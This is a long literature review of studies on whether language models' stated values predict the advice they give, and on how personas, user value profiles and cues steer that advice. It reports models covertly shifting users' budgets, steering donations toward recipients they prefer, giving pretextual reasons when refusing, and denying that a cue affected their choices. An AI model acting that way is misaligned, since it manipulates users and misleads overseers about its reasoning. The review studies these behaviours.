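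A model's policy recommendations are evidence of carry-over only if its training text didn't already contain them. In the right-leaning set of economics answers from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), the reply to a question about the best tax base favours taxing consumption and warns about the costs of taxing capital. A model trained on that answer could recommend a consumption tax just by repeating it. If the same model began to recommend tougher prison sentences, the outlook would have spread beyond the training examples.

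The best numbers come from an older experiment that measured the advice only indirectly. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans play a mayor who divides money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then submitted a final version. The researchers had instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral, but did not tell the participants. The table gives the average change in two of the groups, in percentage points of the budget.

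| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

The participants moved money in the directions expected from the models' politics, so the steering must have affected what the models told them. The results don't show how much the models' own preferred budgets differed, because participants might have followed the advice only partway. The researchers also added instructions about specific topics to strengthen the bias, so the effect may not come from the political label alone.

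An assigned outlook seems to matter less when a task leaves less room for political choices. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave political personas to eight open models and tested them on the Political Compass questionnaire and on detecting hate speech. The larger models' questionnaire answers differed clearly by persona. In detecting hate speech, the persona had only a modest effect compared with the model's size and the group targeted. This fits the ChatGPT example, where the user's politics changed the proposals for improving America but barely changed the description of climate change.

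Asking models to divide a budget would be a good way to measure the carry-over directly, because it forces trade-offs and gives exact figures. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, ran such a test without assigning the models an ideology. They told four models to act as public policy experts and divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Over 48 runs, the models gave pensions about 15% on average, compared with 40% to 45% in reality, and gave housing about four times its real share.

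The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The models had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same budget, and the real-world shares don't include these. The prompts also mentioned housing shortages in both countries. But the models differed a great deal under identical instructions. Claude gave pensions 25.6% of the Spanish budget, and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. Any test of steering would have to compare each model's steered budget with its usual one, since switching from GPT-4o to Claude might change the pension share more than switching from a left-wing to a right-wing persona.

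## Do a model's stated values predict the advice it gives?

A model's answers to a general values questionnaire predict its recommendations poorly, but its opinions about particular options predict them very well. For example, if a model rates one charity donation recipient above another, it will usually tell a user to give to the higher-rated one. Most of the evidence concerns values that the model already expresses or that researchers assign to it, and very few experiments give the user any values.

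### A questionnaire and 3,000 dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with their choices in real people's dilemmas. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, 600 each on work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For every request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one per Schwartz value. The researchers divided these twenty actions into five questions with four options each, producing a set of 15,000 questions called VALACT-15K.

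In one example, a separated parent learns that the father of their three-year-old son plans to take the boy to his new partner's house, which has a bouncy castle in the garden. The parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options are to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about the agreement, to focus on the boy's enjoyment, or to remind the father of the family's traditions and values.

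Huang and colleagues had ten models, five American and five Chinese, choose an action for each dilemma and fill in a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. They then compared how highly a model rated each value with how often it chose the actions written for that value. The correlation averaged only 0.32. They also recruited 55 Americans, 47 of whom passed the attention checks, and found a correlation of 0.41.

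The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, but people's average choices correlated at 0.99 with the models' average choices. One likely reason is that some options are better advice. Proposing a meeting is sensible whatever the parent values, while insisting on one's authority often isn't. If the actions written for some values are generally more sensible, people and models will choose them more often, even if they don't rate those values highly on a questionnaire.

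The two correlations are also based on only ten values, so one or two unusual values can change them a lot. They compare values rather than people, so they don't show whether someone like Ben, who cares about security more than most people do, also picks the safe option more often than most.

The questionnaire may be the less reliable measure. When Huang and colleagues reworded the prompts, the questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% on average and the choices by 2.5%. The two methods can also rank similar values very differently. On the questionnaire, the models put benevolence among their top values. But *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reports that three models, when forced to choose in everyday dilemmas, consistently ranked "Benevolence & Connection" last and preferred exploration and growth. The two studies define their values differently, so the results don't directly contradict each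 other, but a high rating for benevolence doesn't guarantee advice that puts relationships first.

### Telling the model which value to hold

In their second experiment, Huang and colleagues assigned values to four models. For each question, they gave the models a value's name, its definition and some examples, and asked which of the four actions fitted it best. The models picked the intended action 88.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two human experts scored 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions, which suggests the models had little room to improve.

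The researchers then told the same models to be a person who strongly holds the value and to choose as that person would. Accuracy fell slightly, with the largest drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 3.9 points on average and 6.6 points for the value of achievement. The other three models dropped by less, so the average for all four must still have been about 85%.

Huang and colleagues call this drop "role-play resistance", which makes it sound more serious than it is. The models all make nearly the same choices by default, but when assigned a value they usually pick the action that matches it. An assigned value evidently has a strong effect on a forced choice, so similar defaults don't mean the models are hard to steer.

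The researchers also report drops of up to 10% when they count only the questions that a model answered correctly in the first version. This figure is hard to interpret because the model starts with a perfect score on those questions by definition, so even random inconsistency between the two versions will lower its score.

The high scores do not show that a persona would have the same effect in an ordinary conversation. The models had a short list of actions, each written to express a particular value, and one version of the prompt told them to ignore general ethics and personal opinion. The scoring also rewards advice for fitting the value, even if the advice is bad. A model assigned the value of tradition would presumably score a point for telling the parent to remind the father of family traditions, though that is unlikely to settle the dispute. The value was also assigned to the model's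 character, not to a user asking for help.

### Advice on where to donate

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found the strongest link between a model's preferences and its advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they tested five leading models on 72 possible donation recipients. They do not name the models or say what kind of recipients they used.

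The researchers first asked each model which of two recipients had the more positive impact on the world, five times for each of the 2,556 pairs. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of the two to donate to. For each model, the researchers turned the answers to each question into a ranking of all 72 recipients. The correlation between each model's two rankings ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. When a user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation between the model's preferences and the amounts it suggested was 0.80 to 0.91.

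These correlations are high partly because the questions are so similar. An adviser who believes one recipient does more good has an obvious reason to recommend it. Still, nobody told the models to use their own preferences, and a user who asks about two recipients cannot see the ranking behind the answer.

In the summary on the institute's website, Slama and colleagues describe the simulated users as having priorities that match or conflict with the model's preferences. But the users who ask for donation advice don't mention any priorities, except that the second one wants more money to go to "more useful" recipients. The experiment therefore can't show how far a user's priorities would change the advice. To find out, the researchers could have one user say that animals matter most and another say that local schools do, then have both ask the same question.

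To get answers, the researchers began the models' replies for them or instructed the models to begin with a statement of compliance, and they repeated a question up to 100 times if necessary. Without these openings, all five models refused more often when the recipients were ones they rated low.

Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing depending on how much they liked the recipient. When they refused to advise on donating to the recipients they liked most, they called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of cases, compared with 51% to 61% for the recipients they liked least. As with voting advice, a model's explanation for declining is not reliable evidence of why it declined.

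The models' preferences had much less effect on the quality of their work. In another test, the user had to answer a reading question correctly to win $1,000 and promised to donate the prize to a named recipient. Two of the five models were slightly more accurate when they liked the recipient, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In the better of the two positive results, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. Harder research and computer security tasks showed no effect, although there were too few trials to rule out a small one. A model may therefore steer a user's money toward recipients it prefers and still help equally well when the user has chosen a different one.

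### How scoring changes the size of the gap

Researchers use the term "value–action gap" for a mismatch between the values a model claims to hold and the choices it makes. The gap's apparent size depends heavily on how they measure it.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, prepared 14,784 short descriptions of actions, covering 56 values, 12 countries and 11 topics such as health and religion. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each value in a given setting. In a separate task, they had the models choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. On the researchers' main score, which runs from 0 to 1, the models' averages ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The same models' two answers conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases, a smaller gap than those scores might suggest.

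Both results are correct. The main score, F1, leaves out every case in which the model endorsed the value in both tasks, and those cases made up most of the data. The simple percentage of matching answers includes them, but it can overstate how closely the two tasks are related. If a model endorses a value three-quarters of the time in each task, its answers will match about 63% of the time even if they are unrelated. The actual match rates, 81% to 86%, are higher than that, but chance could account for much of the agreement.

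*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) studied written advice instead of multiple-choice answers. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, GPT-4o first stated whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of the ten Schwartz values. It then wrote the advice, and a model judge labelled the values in it. Three other models did the same for about a tenth of the dilemmas. Agreement between the stated values and the advice was 0.44 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. GPT-4o's advice differed from its stated values by a total of about 3.4 steps across the ten values, where going from "encourage" to "neutral" counts as one step.

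Asking a model to reason before it wrote the advice didn't reliably improve the match, which fell by about 0.04 for three of the models and rose by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice, while security was more likely to remain. Someone who wants to take a career risk for achievement may therefore get more cautious advice, even when the model's reasoning mentioned achievement. The model judge probably caused some of the measured gap, since its labels did not always match those of human readers.

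Results also change when models are allowed not to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values should take priority, drawing the pairs from 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and care. They compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems, and varied whether the models could answer "equal" or "depends" instead of choosing a value.

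| Options when stating values | Options in the dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two values | Two actions | Varies widely between models |
| Two values, "equal" or "depends" | Two actions | Much higher, for example up from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Two values, "equal" or "depends" | Two actions, "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

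Mahajan and colleagues left undecided answers out of the rankings. When the models could decline to rank two values, leaving out those answers removed their weak preferences and kept the strong ones, which predicted their choices better. When the models could also decline to choose an action, many did so almost every time. Too few choices remained to build a reliable ranking, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean that the models acted against their values. Still, the result shows that a high correlation in a forced choice may not carry over to ordinary chats.

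The researchers then tried to close the gap by steering each model, putting its own ranking of the 16 values in the system prompt and telling it always to follow the higher-ranked value. A few models became somewhat more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models. This may be because long lists of values are hard for a model to apply. Mahajan and colleagues point to earlier work in which such prompts improved the match by about 23% for a set of three values but only 4% for a set of six.

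The scoring may also partly explain the mismatch. When a model chooses an action, every value that supports it counts as a winner. Suppose the prompt ranks truthfulness first and creativity last, but both support the same action. A model that follows truthfulness then also gives creativity a win. Even a model that followed the prompt perfectly might therefore not reproduce its ranking. A more direct test would count how often the model chose the action supported by the highest-ranked value.

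### Do prompted objectives govern decisions?

Medical decisions allow a more exact test, because researchers can express a goal as a penalty for each kind of mistake. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or to defer the decision. They asked in separate prompts how likely the illness was. They then used both sets of answers to work out which penalties would best explain the model's decisions.

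Leaving deferral aside, suppose the chance of illness is p. The expected costs are:

Diagnosing illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Diagnosing health: p × cost of a missed illness

Suppose that, by a model's stated values, a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. The model should then diagnose illness whenever its probability is above 20%, because above that point a diagnosis has the lower expected harm. If it does so only above 33%, it is acting as if a missed illness were just twice as bad. Economists call a goal inferred from choices a revealed preference.

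The models described their own goals inaccurately. They tended to overstate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, relative to what their decisions implied. The weights they reported for these errors correctly predicted only 24% of decisions for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 58% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, with DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout in between. Weights inferred from the decisions predicted 61% to 82%. The researchers chose the inferred weights to fit the decisions, so these weights were bound to predict better, but the difference is large for most of the models.

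Yamin and colleagues also put specific costs in the prompt and told the models to use them, much as a client might tell an adviser which risks matter most. The decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. For GPT-5, 12.5% of the results moved the wrong way with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

In some of the medical settings, the models deferred almost every decision. They deferred less often when the prompt included the probability of illness, even if that number was the model's own earlier estimate. How often a model defers can thus depend on how the prompt presents the uncertainty, as well as on how much weight the model gives to avoiding errors.

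*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "revealed preference" more strictly, applying it only to choices whose consequences the model then faces. In the experiment, 20 models chose which of two questions to answer and then had to answer it. All 20 tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgments or product recommendations, and questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. By this standard, choosing an action in a made-up dilemma is only a stated preference. The distinction matters less for advice, because the recommendation is the behaviour that affects the user. The experiment doesn't show whether a model gives worse or vaguer advice on the questions it tends to avoid.

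### Why the results differ so much

The studies that compare a model's stated values with its own behaviour ask for very different kinds of statement.

| Study | What the model stated | What it then did | How well they matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slama and colleagues | Which recipient has the more positive impact | Told a user which one to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Shen and colleagues | Whether it agreed with a value in a given country and topic | Chose between two actions | Same side in 81% to 86% of cases |
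| Rakshit and colleagues | Which values the advice should encourage in this dilemma | Wrote the advice | 0.44 to 0.48, with about 0.30 for random labels |
| Yamin and colleagues | How costly each mistake is | Made a diagnosis or deferred | 24% to 58% of decisions |
| Huang and colleagues | How much it resembles people with various values | Chose one of four actions | Correlation of about 0.3 |

The results probably differ because some statements concern the options more directly than others. A model that says recipient A does more good than recipient B needs little further reasoning to recommend A. A model that says it values benevolence still has to decide which action is benevolent, how much benevolence matters in this case, and how to account for cost, risk and everyone else involved. The parent in the bouncy castle example could show benevolence by letting the boy go or by protecting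 him from a confusing introduction.

Asking about values in a specific situation isn't enough to close the gap between stated values and advice. Rakshit and colleagues asked about values in the same dilemma that the model then gave advice on, and the match was still modest. A statement about values in a dilemma is still less direct than a statement about what the user should do.

The difference between questionnaires and paired comparisons probably matters too, but less. On a questionnaire, a model can rate both self-direction and security highly, which doesn't help predict its advice when Ana has to give up one for the other. In a paired comparison, it has to rank them. But the format alone can't explain the contrast, because Mahajan and colleagues used paired comparisons for both values and actions and still found low correlations for some models. Slama and colleagues found high correlations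 even when the user asked for a division of $100,000 instead of a choice between two recipients.

The range of recipients in the donation study may also have increased the agreement between rankings. If a few of the 72 were widely admired and a few widely disliked, any two sensible rankings would agree about them. Readers can't check this because the researchers withheld the names. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by asking the same models about broad values, the considerations in a particular dilemma and the available actions, then testing which answers best predict the advice.

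### Does a persona make a model more consistent?

A persona might narrow the gap by giving the model a fuller picture of what someone cares about. *Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this with 616 dilemmas. In one, a family holds its annual heritage retreat next to a new centre for extreme sports, and the model must decide how to spend the free time. Each dilemma had six actions, three that served a chosen value to different degrees and three that opposed it. In a separate question, the model rated how strongly it agreed with the value.

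Without a persona, the models most often rated their agreement with a value as "strongly agree", but most often chose an action that served it only mildly. This is a gap by Lakerveld's measure, though many reasonable people behave the same way. For example, someone who loves adventure might still spend most of a family weekend with the family.

Lakerveld then gave the models twelve personas, each a list of ten attitudes on subjects such as religion, national pride and trust in other people. Moderate personas reduced Qwen3.6-27B's average gap between stated value and action from 0.64 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 2, because both answers moved toward the middle. But they didn't make the model more likely to choose an action on the same side as its stated value. Personas with extreme but consistent attitudes did improve the agreement between value and action, from 0.69 to 0.80 for the same model.

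Personas with mixed attitudes, such as belief in God combined with support for abortion rights, narrowed the gap least, and for GPT-OSS 20B they widened it from 0.56 to 0.65. This is a serious weakness, since many people hold such mixed views. Personas written in ordinary sentences also narrowed the gap less than labelled lists did, and users normally describe themselves in sentences. Lakerveld warns against relying on these results when using a model for personal advice. A model could also be consistent but wrong about the person if it misunderstood the persona in the same way in both answers.

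An assigned identity may also weaken when the task changes. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics. The models then answered questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted. The researchers scored how mixed the expressed traits were, from 0 if every reply showed the same trait to 1 if the replies were evenly split or neutral. Averaged over the tasks, political personas scored 0.36 to 0.70, depending on the model, while happy and sad personas scored 0 to 0.26.

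The models expressed their personas most consistently in questionnaires, essays and posts. In chats, they did not express assigned traits more consistently than unassigned ones by a statistically significant margin. But the opening questions were about everyday subjects such as work, family, music and television, and a socialist has no reason to mention socialism when discussing music. The scoring counted such neutral replies as inconsistent. The weak result in chats therefore shows that models often don't express a political persona when the subject isn't political. None of the eight opening questions asked for advice.

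## Does giving a model the user's value profile change its personal and moral advice?

Giving a model the user's value profile changes which values its advice expresses, at least according to automatic scoring. Human readers noticed only a slight difference in the one version they checked. It is still unknown how often a profile changes what the model tells the user to do. Adding a single sentence can change a model's choice in a moral dilemma, though sometimes in the opposite direction to the one intended.

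The most detailed evidence on value profiles comes from Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who gave models the measured values of real people.

### From 57 answers to two values

A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans filled in the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. Many of them had similar values, so the researchers kept the 152 profiles that differed most from one another, with eight for each of the nineteen values. The results therefore describe a more varied group than the general public.

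Language models then wrote requests for advice in which two values conflict. The final set has 1,501 scenarios covering 132 pairs of values, and three model judges checked that both sides of each conflict were about equally defensible. In one scenario, the eldest cousin can see that Aunt Lila is exhausted from looking after a grandmother who is having chemotherapy, but Lila has asked everyone not to make a fuss. The cousin could propose a shared care rota, which might embarrass Lila, or stay quiet and let her set the pace.

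The researchers used most of the scenarios to train and tune their methods and kept 132, one for each pair of values, for the final test. They combined each of these with each of the 152 profiles, which gave 20,064 replies for every method that used information about the user.

Most of a person's nineteen values have little to do with any one question. A language model therefore rates how relevant each value is to the request, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a simple rule combines this with the profile:

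score = importance to the user × relevance to the question

Importance is measured against the person's own average, so it can be negative. Here is an invented user with four values that bear on the question:

| Value | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Security | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Achievement | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

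The rule keeps the two highest scores, those for self-direction and security. Security matters most to this user but scores second because it is only partly relevant. The prompt tells the model to follow these two values and to give less weight to up to two relevant values that the user rates below average, in this case achievement.

The relevance ratings can determine the advice. If the model had rated security as irrelevant, benevolence would have replaced it, and the advice would probably have focused more on other people and less on safety.

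The example also shows a weakness of the rule. Self-direction and security lie on opposite sides of the circle of values, and the prompt describes both as strong priorities without giving their scores. If this user asks whether to leave a secure job, the prompt doesn't show which value should take priority. The researchers stopped at two values because steering the model's internal state toward more of them weakened the effect of each and made the text less coherent.

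### How closely the advice matched the user

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In the simplest condition it knew nothing about the user. In the others it received one of the following:

- the user's age, gender, party and ethnicity
- the full profile, with all nineteen values sorted into five levels of priority
- the selected values alone
- the selected values combined with activation steering or fine-tuning toward them

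A model judge then rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each reply expressed each value. For the values relevant to the scenario, the researchers compared the order of these ratings with the order in the user's profile. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

The invented user ranks security first, then self-direction, benevolence and achievement. If a reply expresses benevolence most, then security, self-direction and achievement, the correlation between the two orders is 0.4. A model could get this score by giving everyone the same kind-hearted advice. If the reply instead expresses self-direction most, then security, benevolence and achievement, the correlation rises to 0.8.

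A second model judge rated the logic of each reply from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Rank correlation with the user's values | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.522 | 3.41 |

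Demographic details made almost no difference, even though they included the user's party, and a political label can greatly change a model's stated opinions. One reason is that age, gender and party are weak predictors of an individual's values. The demographic prompt was also less strict, since the model had to tailor its advice only "when relevant", while the value prompts required a recommendation consistent with the user's values. A stricter demographic prompt might have had more effect.

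Giving the model two selected values worked better than giving it the full profile, but selecting the relevant values apparently helps little unless the model also gets a list of values to give less weight. In a separate run without that list, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile.

Fine-tuning without the prompt scored 0.377, about the same as the prompt alone, so each method seems to add to the other's effect. Part of the advantage of fine-tuning may come from the scoring, because GPT-4o wrote the training advice and a smaller version of GPT-4o rated the values in the replies. Even with the best method, the overlap between the user's top value and the one the reply expressed most strongly was only 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 without a profile.

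The pattern held for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a larger commercial model. Its correlations were 0.064 with no profile, 0.067 with demographics, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with the selected values. The researchers could not use activation steering or fine-tuning because they had no access to the model's internals. With Qwen3-8B, another small open model, the selected values alone gave a correlation of 0.541. Adding activation steering raised it only to 0.543, while logical quality fell from 3.49 to 2.74. A good prompt may therefore be enough for a model that follows instructions well. All three models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may follow a value profile more closely.

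Advice can also be corrected after it is written. Rakshit and colleagues had a group of models compare a reply with a target list of values and rewrite it where the two differed. This brought the advice closer to the target than correcting the model's reasoning beforehand did. The target was the model's own stated values, but the procedure could presumably use a user's profile instead.

The loss of logical quality may be smaller than the table suggests. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave 52 people the same instructions as the model judge. The people's average rating fell from 4.10 without a profile to 3.88 with fine-tuning, while the judge's fell from 3.97 to 3.41. The researchers suspect that the judge gives lower ratings to advice that favours self-interest. That is plausible, but the human ratings are weak evidence for it, because people who rated the same reply agreed only slightly more than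 chance would predict. Ratings this noisy can also hide a real decline.

### What readers noticed

In another check, 51 people each read ten replies, five written without a profile and five with the selected values. They rated how strongly each reply emphasised six values, from 1 to 6.

| Values rated | No profile | Selected values |
|---|---|---|
| The targeted values | 4.44 | 4.62 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 |
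| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 |

The targeted values rose by 0.19 points before rounding, less than 4% of the scale's range. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. Since the other ratings barely moved, the effect is probably real, but an ordinary user might never notice it.

This seems to conflict with the rank correlation, which nearly tripled from 0.131 to 0.372. One explanation is that the ratings started high, because each scenario involves a conflict between particular values that any sensible reply would discuss, with or without a profile. Rank correlation also ignores the size of differences, so if a reply expresses four values almost equally, slightly more emphasis on one can change the whole order. And the model judge's ratings correlated only moderately with the readers' (0.48), so the judge may have responded to differences that people did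 not see.

The readers rated only replies produced by prompting, which had the weakest effect of the three targeted methods. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose prompting because fine-tuning also changes a reply's style, which could have influenced the ratings. Advice from the stronger methods might differ more visibly, but the researchers did not test this with people.

### Did the recommended option change?

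The increase of 0.19 could come from small wording changes in many replies or from reversed recommendations in a few. If reversing a recommendation raised the rating of the targeted value by two points, for example, reversals in about one reply in ten would explain the whole increase. The averages are consistent with both possibilities, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not report how often the recommended option changed. They wanted the advice to reflect the user's priorities and did not try to predict or match the user's decisions.

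The paper's example of a user offered a six-month residency shows that the advice can reverse. After fine-tuning toward achievement and self-direction, the model's reply began "Take the residency opportunity." With the selected values only in the prompt, the reply also favoured the residency, but less decisively, and ended by suggesting that the user consider whether the chance would come again. The paper describes the reply without any personal information as advice to stay, but prints a copy of the user's question in its place. The clearest contrast is therefore between the fine-tuned model's reply and the reply based on demographic details, which advised the user to stay.

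You can't tell from a score for expressed values which option a model recommended, because the same value can support either option. In the Aunt Lila case, one reply shows care by urging the cousin to propose the rota, for the sake of the grandmother's health and Lila's own. Advising the cousin to let Lila stay in charge and quietly bring meals would also show care.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* shows systematically that the same value can support either decision. For each dilemma, a model wrote four replies, one for each combination of the two possible decisions and the two competing values. For example, a parent who puts family first and has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children could be advised to choose the time because being present is how to care for them, or the promotion because the extra money is. The researchers kept only dilemmas where readers who did not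 know the intended answers could identify both the decision and the value behind it at least 85% of the time, so that the two could be scored separately.

The same study suggests that a user's values alone seldom determine what to recommend in an everyday dilemma. The researchers started with 200 dilemmas and looked for ones in which two opposing values clearly favoured different options. Only 18 passed their filter. Some of the others failed for different reasons, such as not being an everyday situation, so the share with a clear link between value and option is probably higher than 9%.

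Poole and Jahanbakhsh's scenarios are well suited to counting how often a value profile changes the model's recommendation. Each has two defined sides, and all 152 users asked about the same 132 situations. A judge could label which side each reply favours, and researchers could then compare the replies given to pairs of users with opposite priorities, like Ana and Ben. The scenarios, prompts and code are public but the users' profiles are not, so another team could run this test with new participants.

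### Which users get the poorest match

Poole and Jahanbakhsh grouped users by their most important value and found that the advice was the poorest match overall for those who put power, status or achievement first. The table shows Gemini's rank correlations for some of these groups.

| User's most important value | No profile | Full profile | Selected values | Gain from selected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
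| Power over people | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Public image | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Achievement | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Freedom of action | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Caring for people close to them | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Equality and justice for everyone | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The researchers conjecture that models give cautious and considerate advice by default, which makes it easier to steer them toward advice that fits those tendencies than toward advice to seek power or status.

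The figures support this explanation for power. Without a profile, Gemini's advice slightly opposed the priorities of users who valued power most, and even the full profile brought the match barely above zero. The selected values improved the match for these users more than for most others in the table, but they still ended up behind because their starting match was so low. Achievement fits the explanation less well, since users who put it first started with one of the better matches and gained the least.

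Logical quality was also lower for self-interested values. When the researchers combined the prompt with activation steering to push Llama toward two such values, the judge's average rating fell to 2.78. Someone who wants frank advice about getting ahead may get advice that is poorly reasoned and fits them poorly, unless the judge is biased against that kind of advice.

Other evidence is mixed. Rakshit and colleagues observed that GPT-4o tends to leave achievement, power and stimulation out of its advice, which fits the conjecture. But with Gemini and the selected values, users who put stimulation first had a correlation of 0.40, one of the best in the study. The preference for exploration and growth over care in *Growth First, Care Second?* also fits poorly with the idea of a considerate default, although growth is not the same as power.

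### Moral choices after a one-sentence cue

In a moral dilemma, the user's preference should be only one consideration. Blandfort and colleagues used dilemmas about which of two groups to save to show how far a short cue about such a preference can move a model's choice. The groups had between one and ten members and differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness.

Each cue came in two versions that favoured opposite groups. Some cues described the user's wishes, as in "I personally would prefer to save" one group. Others told the model that it belonged to one of the groups, cited a survey, or showed three examples in which someone had chosen the smaller group. The cues moved the models' choices by 15.0 percentage points on average, and by 12.3 points in the everyday dilemmas, where each cue appealed to the main value behind one of the options.

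If both versions of a cue worked as intended, two users with opposite values would get answers about 25 points apart in the everyday dilemmas. That is a clear effect, but they could still get the same answer in up to three-quarters of cases.

In the life-saving dilemmas, the cues sometimes backfired. DeepSeek normally saved six old people over five young ones, but after a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six of eight attempts. DeepSeek rarely reacted this way, but when GPT-5.2 answered without reasoning, three-quarters of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. In their written reasoning, models often treated a cue as pressure to discriminate and overcorrected for it. When the researchers later asked about such backfires, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice in 78% of cases.

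Backfires were nearly absent in the everyday dilemmas, which the researchers attribute to cues that appealed to values instead of favouring groups of people. This is reassuring for personal advice, because there is little reason for a model to resist a user who cares more about honesty than about keeping the peace, whereas there is good reason to resist one who wants it to save the rich before the poor.

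When the models reasoned before answering the life-saving dilemmas, the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and assigned identities shrank by 65% on average, while the effect of examples more than tripled. If the same holds outside forced choices, describing a few past decisions might steer a reasoning model more than stating a preference would.

*DailyDilemmas* (2024), an earlier study of the same everyday dilemmas, tried to steer GPT-4-turbo with system prompts that clearly stated values, but found the prompts ineffective. Newer models may follow such instructions better. The cues in the later study also appealed directly to the value behind one option, so the model had less to work out.

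New facts about a situation can also change a model's judgment. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details about consequences, emotions or relationships to moral dilemmas. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a moral rule. People also responded to these details, but different ones affected them most. Activation steering could make a model more or less sensitive to such details, so a developer could adjust how much a user's circumstances count without choosing a value for the model to favour.

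Training can make a model follow a moral theory without being prompted to. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning and deciding in line with one theory, then tested it on unfamiliar dilemmas without mentioning the theory. The model's score for utilitarian choices rose from about 0.21 to 0.96, and in a separate run its score for duty-based choices rose from 0.21 to 0.66. Training toward virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, worked less well. *MoReBench* (2025) found a similar imbalance with prompts. Models explicitly told to use a particular theory did best with utilitarian and duty-based ethics, averaging about 65%, and worse with the other three theories. A user who wants advice based on virtue or mutual agreement may therefore get advice that follows the chosen theory less closely.

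### Who was in the wrong?

People also ask chatbots to judge their quarrels. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 131 relationship conflicts on which human readers had disagreed strongly. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models played 500 personas and rated who was more to blame, on a scale from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the other people involved).

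Political outlook and personality affected the ratings most, while social class had no significant effect. The models blamed the author least when given libertarian-left personas and most when given authoritarian-right ones. But three of the four models still tended to blame the author whatever the persona. Their average ratings were below the midpoint of 3 for every group, as were their averages without a persona.

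Personas sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same quarrel, which averages can hide. In the second part of the study, the researchers staged debates between personas that had disagreed in this way, but they do not say how common such conflicts were.

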